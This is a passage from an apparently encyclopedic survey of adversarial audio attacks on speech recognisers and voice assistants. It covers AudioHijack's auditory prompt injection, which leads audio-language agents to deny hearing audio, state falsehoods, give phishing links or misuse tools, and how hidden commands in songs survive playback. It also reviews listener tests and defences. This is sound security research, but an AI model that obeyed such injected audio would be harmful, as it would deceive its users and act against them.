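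One proposed defence sends each recording to several recognisers and raises an alarm if their transcripts disagree, on the assumption that an attack made for one will not fool the others. ZQ-Attack undermines that assumption, since all ten commands still succeeded on all four services when the detector compared up to four recognisers.

### Voice agents that take in sound directly

Some newer voice agents process speech directly with an audio-language model, a large language model that takes in sound as well as text, instead of transcribing it first. Some can also search the web, download files or send email. Attackers of these agents therefore try to cause a false response or an unwanted action rather than a false transcript.

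Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Devil's Whisper*, studied this threat in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, using an attack called AudioHijack. They assumed that a user gives the agent a recording from elsewhere, such as a meeting or a piece of music, and asks for something harmless. The attacker has altered the recording but cannot see or change the user's request.

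The attack uses an open model's gradients to find a change to the audio that makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose. The model may then act on those words as if the user had asked it to. The team optimised each recording against many different requests so that it would work with new ones, and shaped the change to resemble room echo instead of added noise.

The success rates of 79 to 96 per cent in the paper's abstract are for open models to which the team had full access. The researchers tested the commercial agents by sending them recordings that had already worked on an open model, using the companies' programming interfaces. The percentages below show how often each agent behaved as the researchers intended.

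| Intended behaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies hearing the audio | 88 | 97 | 57 |
| Refuses the request | 98 | 93 | 65 |
| States something false | 83 | 55 | 37 |
| Gives a phishing link | 67 | 52 | 14 |
| Adopts another persona | 53 | 71 | 55 |
| Misuses a tool | 58 | 65 | 41 |

The first two agents had open versions that the attacker could download and use as substitutes. The team did not know exactly how the companies presented the tools to the models, but the attack was otherwise close to white-box. On average, nearly three-quarters of the trials on each agent succeeded.

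Voxtral Small is the better test of transfer because the team made the recordings using the open version of Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different and much smaller language model. The average success rate fell to 45 per cent, and the phishing link, which the agent had to reproduce exactly, appeared in only 14 per cent of trials. The attacker still had a copy of the target's audio encoder, and the team acknowledges that transfer between unrelated families of models remains weak.

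The evidence that people would not notice the change is also limited. The study reports SNRs of about 29 to 30 dB, but it measured them against a version of each original recording that already had an echo, so they leave out much of the audible difference and cannot be compared with the figures for ZQ-Attack. The study assessed sound quality only with computed measures, not with human listeners.

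Warning the model about hidden instructions did little to stop most of the attacks. A more promising detector compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request, and caught 93 per cent of the altered recordings. When the team changed the attack to draw less of the model's attention, the detector caught 69 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

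## What happens when the sound is played to a real device

A recording that fools a transcription service when uploaded as a file must pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone to reach a voice assistant. Each of these changes the sound, and a perturbation that depends on fine detail may stop working. Attackers therefore make the perturbation more robust to these changes, which usually makes it louder, and play the recording close to the device. Tests published up to 2024 show that such attacks can work on real assistants, though often only after several plays.

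### From loudspeaker to microphone

Loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies more strongly than others, and microphones have an uneven response of their own. The room adds echoes, so the microphone picks up the direct sound followed by weaker, delayed copies from the walls and furniture. A simple model of what the device receives is

received sound = (x + δ) ∗ s ∗ r ∗ m + n

where x + δ is the altered recording, n is the background noise, and s, r and m describe the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and rescaled copies of a sound.

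Echoes smear each short frame of sound into the next, so parts of the perturbation that the attacker tuned separately overlap. The attacker also cannot control when the device starts dividing the sound into frames. Distance weakens the played sound, while the noise at the microphone stays the same. In a bedroom test by Cheng and colleagues, one loudspeaker's sound fell from about 76 dB at 15 centimetres to 57 dB at two metres.

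A white-box attacker can account for this whole chain when computing the perturbation. Protopopov (2026) did this for an open-source recogniser in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*. At every step, the algorithm filtered the altered recording to imitate the loudspeaker and microphone, added the echoes of more than 700 simulated rooms and shifted the start by random amounts. It also penalised any part of the perturbation that a listener should be able to hear over the carrier.

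Protopopov played each finished recording ten times through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The best one produced the exact target phrase in four of the ten plays. This fell to two without the loudspeaker and microphone filter, one without the time shifts, and zero without the simulated rooms. The perturbation was still audible as noise.

Surprisingly, the recording made without the audibility penalty never worked. This may be because its search took only one hour, compared with 11.5 hours for the best recording. Other white-box attacks have done better, and Zheng and colleagues cite one that succeeded 90 per cent of the time at distances of up to six metres.

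Black-box attackers use simpler precautions. Devil's Whisper adds random noise to the song during the search, and Chen and colleagues generally tried a recording on the devices only if the transcription service had recognised it with a confidence score of at least 0.6. The playback version of ALIF sends each candidate to the service twice, once with added white noise, and keeps it only if both transcripts are correct. This raises the number of queries to about 400 per recording. Cheng and colleagues did not simulate echoes because they had found that echoes had little effect in home-sized rooms.

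Perturbations that are robust enough to survive playback are easier to hear. ZQ-Attack's recordings had a mean SNR of 21.91 dB when Fang and colleagues sent them as files but 15.77 dB when they played them to devices, so the perturbations played to devices had about four times as much power relative to the song.

### The 2019 device tests

Chen and colleagues played their altered songs in two meeting rooms in October 2019. The songs measured 65 to 75 dB, roughly the range from conversation at a metre to music in a living room, against a background of about 50 dB.

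The team's attack succeeded for 49 of 50 commands overall, but a command had to work only twice in up to 30 plays to count. Ten of the 50 commands targeted IBM, which had no voice assistant to attack, so the team played the songs, recorded them with a phone and uploaded the recordings to IBM's transcription service. On real devices, the score was 39 out of 40.

Under the two-success rule, all ten Google Assistant commands counted as successes, but the phone acted in only 120 of 300 plays, or 40 per cent. "Call 911" worked 19 times out of 30, while "open YouTube" worked four times. The Wi-Fi command failed on the iPhone SE that the team used for the other nine, and succeeded only on an iPhone 8 with a different loudspeaker.

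The other devices responded more often, with success rates per play of 49 per cent on Microsoft's Cortana, 59 per cent on the Amazon Echo and 69 per cent on the Google Home speaker, excluding the one command that failed on Google Home. Hardware made a large difference even within one company's products. A "take a picture" recording, apparently the same one judging by its SNR, worked in five of 30 plays on the Google Assistant phone and 24 of 30 on Google Home.

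The longest distances the team reported were 200 centimetres for the Echo and 50 centimetres for Cortana. Each figure comes from a single command, and both commands were unusually reliable, working in 28 and 29 of their 30 plays. Most of the other recordings would probably fail at shorter distances.

In July 2019, the team tested plain mixtures of a song and a spoken command. To make these work about as often as the altered songs, the team had to lower the song's volume until the SNR averaged about 3 dB, compared with 11 dB for the altered songs. The spoken command then had about half the power of the music, whereas the perturbation in the altered songs had about a twelfth.

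The exception was "take a picture". At the same SNR, the plain mixture worked nine times out of ten and the altered song only five. But 60 per cent of listeners could identify the command in a mixture, and none could in the altered song.

### Why the Echo was easier than Amazon's transcription service

All ten adversarial commands worked when played to the Echo, compared with four when sent as files to Amazon Transcribe, even though playback should make an attack harder. The Echo also always recognized the plain synthetic commands that Transcribe had trouble recognizing.

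Chen and colleagues suggest that Amazon may have used different models for Transcribe and the Echo, or that the Echo accepted commands at a lower threshold. A low threshold would help a speaker respond to people across a noisy room, but it would also let through more disguised commands. In either case, a company's transcription service is an imperfect stand-in for its assistant, so the team tried recordings on the Echo even when Transcribe had rejected them.

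### Later attacks and their test conditions

NI-Occam, the 2021 attack that sends no queries, succeeded with 26 of 50 combinations of command and assistant. Zheng and colleagues played the recordings from 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory and allowed three tries. A plain mixture of song and command, at an SNR of 7 dB, succeeded with only ten of the 50, but on Siri it succeeded with five commands, almost as many as NI-Occam's six.

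In a further test of NI-Occam, the success rate rose to 70 per cent by about 17 plays and then stayed there up to 30. Some of the remaining recordings probably never work, since more plays would otherwise have brought more successes. In a noisy café, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres away, the success rate was only 20 per cent on the Echo and Siri.

Fang and colleagues tested ZQ-Attack from ten centimetres away in a quiet office. They made ten recordings for each command and played each one up to three times. All ten commands worked on both Siri and Alexa, and an average of 6.6 of the ten recordings for each command succeeded.

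ALIF plays garbled speech instead of a song. With the best of 14 settings, it worked within ten plays at 15 centimetres for eight of ten commands on an Echo Dot and seven of 12 phrases on Cortana. Averaged over all the settings, the success rates were about 51 per cent on the Echo Dot and 45 per cent on Cortana.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of distance, using seven recordings, three brands of loudspeaker and two rooms. The overall success rate was 73 per cent at 15 centimetres and 30 per cent at two metres. At two metres, it was 43 per cent in the bedroom but only 17 per cent in the meeting room, where the team suspected echoes were stronger. Six of the seven recordings worked on the Echo when they were about 25 dB louder than the background noise, but only three did when they were about 13 dB louder.

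The table gives the year of testing for Devil's Whisper and the year of publication for the other attacks.

| Attack | Device | Distance | Background noise | Plays allowed | Commands that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Whisper, 2019 | Google Assistant | 5–50 cm | About 50 dB | 30, at least two successes | 10 of 10 |
| Devil's Whisper, 2019 | Amazon Echo | 5–200 cm | About 50 dB | 30, at least two successes | 10 of 10 |
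| NI-Occam, 2021 | Five assistants | 15 cm | Quiet laboratory | 3 | 26 of 50 |
| ZQ-Attack, 2024 | Siri and Alexa | 10 cm | About 35 dB | 3 for each of ten recordings | 20 of 20 |
| ALIF, 2024 | Amazon Echo | 15 cm | Ordinary bedroom | 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ALIF, 2024 | Cortana | 15 cm | Ordinary bedroom | 10 | 7 of 12 |

These scores can't be used to rank the attacks, because the number of plays alone can change a result substantially. On Google Assistant, "open YouTube" worked in four of 30 plays. If each play is independent, the command has a 35 per cent chance of working at least once in three plays. The same calculation for all ten Google Assistant commands gives about seven expected successes if each is played three times, instead of ten.

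ZQ-Attack's perfect score also reflects a generous scoring rule, which gives each command up to 30 chances to work (ten recordings, played three times each). An attacker with only one recording would fail more often. The tests also differed in their devices, device software, commands and distances.

Comparing attacks within one study is more informative than comparing results across studies. Fang and colleagues tested both NI-Occam and ZQ-Attack on Siri and Alexa. NI-Occam succeeded with four commands on Siri and five on Alexa, while ZQ-Attack succeeded with ten on each.

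### What listeners noticed

Few people understood the hidden commands, but most noticed that something was wrong with the sound. Chen and colleagues collected 70 valid questionnaires from people recruited online. On average, 66 per cent heard noise in the Devil's Whisper songs, 16 per cent heard someone talking and 18 per cent thought the music was normal. Nobody recognised more than half the words of a command after one hearing, and 1.4 per cent did after two. For the plain mixtures that worked about as often on the devices, 43 per cent recognised more than half the words after one hearing and 65 per cent did after two.

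The 37 volunteers who listened to NI-Occam recognised 6.4 per cent of the commands after one hearing. They recognised commands meant for the Echo 12 per cent of the time, and those meant for Siri less often.

In Fang and colleagues' test, recognition after two hearings was 22.63 per cent through headphones and 3.68 per cent through laptop speakers. The participants always used the speakers first, so some of the difference may come from having already heard the recordings. The test also included Occam, which produces files for transcription services, so the participants may have heard the quieter file versions of ZQ-Attack rather than the louder ones made for devices.

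Listeners' language skills can also affect the results. Cheng and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe ALIF's garbled speech. The word error rate was 88 per cent for non-native English speakers and 55 per cent for native speakers. Only five of the listeners were native speakers, but the gap suggests that testing mostly non-native speakers could make a hidden command seem harder to understand than it is.

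### When the vendor updates the system

A recording that works today may stop working after an update. In January 2019, seven Devil's Whisper recordings made for other companies' systems also worked on Siri, though the team had to wake Siri first. From July 2019, the recordings no longer worked.

The update may not have been aimed at adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues also tried eight plain mixtures of song and command on Siri, and only one worked, so they suspected that Apple had made Siri ignore speech over music. If Apple did add this protection, it was incomplete or did not last. Five of the ten plain mixtures in Zheng and colleagues' 2021 study worked on Siri, as did all ten ZQ-Attack commands in 2024.

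Most ALIF recordings still worked on the transcription services after three months, and three more tests over the next 15 days gave exactly the same results. This is more consistent with occasional updates that disable some recordings at once than with a steady decline. The team did not test altered songs over the same period, so the trial cannot show that ALIF recordings last longer. The trial also used audio files rather than sound played aloud.

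All these device tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the ZQ-Attack tests used an iPhone 13 and a second-generation Echo Dot. Protopopov's 2026 experiment is more recent, but it attacked an open model from 2020, not a commercial assistant. These results don't show how often such attacks would work on the assistants of late 2026.

### Defences that change or check the sound

Downsampling lowers a recording's sampling rate and then restores it, which removes the highest frequencies. Downsampling to 12,000 samples per second, for example, removes everything above 6,000 hertz. Chen and colleagues tried this on recordings that had worked in the IBM playback test. When they reduced the rate from 8,000 to 5,600 samples per second, 20 per cent of the recordings still worked, and at 5,200 none did. The service still recognised ordinary speech after the same treatment.

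Lowering a recording's sampling rate stops some attacks better than others. Reducing it to 12,000 samples per second cut the number of NI-Occam commands that worked on Cortana from six to three, and 39 per cent of the ALIF files that had worked before still worked. The same step stopped every Occam recording but very few of ZQ-Attack's. An attacker who knows which sampling rates the defence uses can also allow for them when making the recording.

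Smoothing replaces each sample with an average of itself and its neighbours, which blurs small, rapid changes. Smoothing with one neighbour on each side cut the number of Occam commands that worked on Alibaba's service from ten to two, and using three neighbours stopped them all. Four NI-Occam commands still worked on Cortana in both cases. ZQ-Attack lost at most one command on one of the four transcription services.

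An attacker's best way around both defences may be to leave more real speech in the recording, as ZQ-Attack appears to do, but people may then hear that speech too.

A third check compares the transcript of part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript. Cutting an adversarial example often changes its transcript, whereas ordinary speech should give much the same words. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this check separated Occam's recordings perfectly from natural commands. For NI-Occam, it scored 68 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50, and it detected none of ZQ-Attack's ten commands.

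A provider could instead train the recogniser on altered recordings. When Zheng and colleagues did this with a small open-source model, NI-Occam succeeded with three commands instead of ten, but the model's word error rate on ordinary speech rose from about 11 to 20 per cent. Training on only five hours of speech took ten days on six graphics processors.

Loudspeaker detection would reject any command not spoken by a live person. A device could look for a loudspeaker's electromagnetic field or use a model trained to distinguish played sound from a human voice. Chen and colleagues proposed this defense but did not measure how well it would stop their attack. They note that an attacker might escape detection by playing the sound from further away, although ALIF's results suggest that many recordings would then fail.

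PhantomSound avoids the problem by playing its fragments while the user is speaking, so the device also hears a live voice. Guo and colleagues report that it got past three such detectors more than 95 per cent of the time. But it works by changing a command the user is already giving, so it would not help an attacker who wants a song to trigger the device when nobody is speaking.
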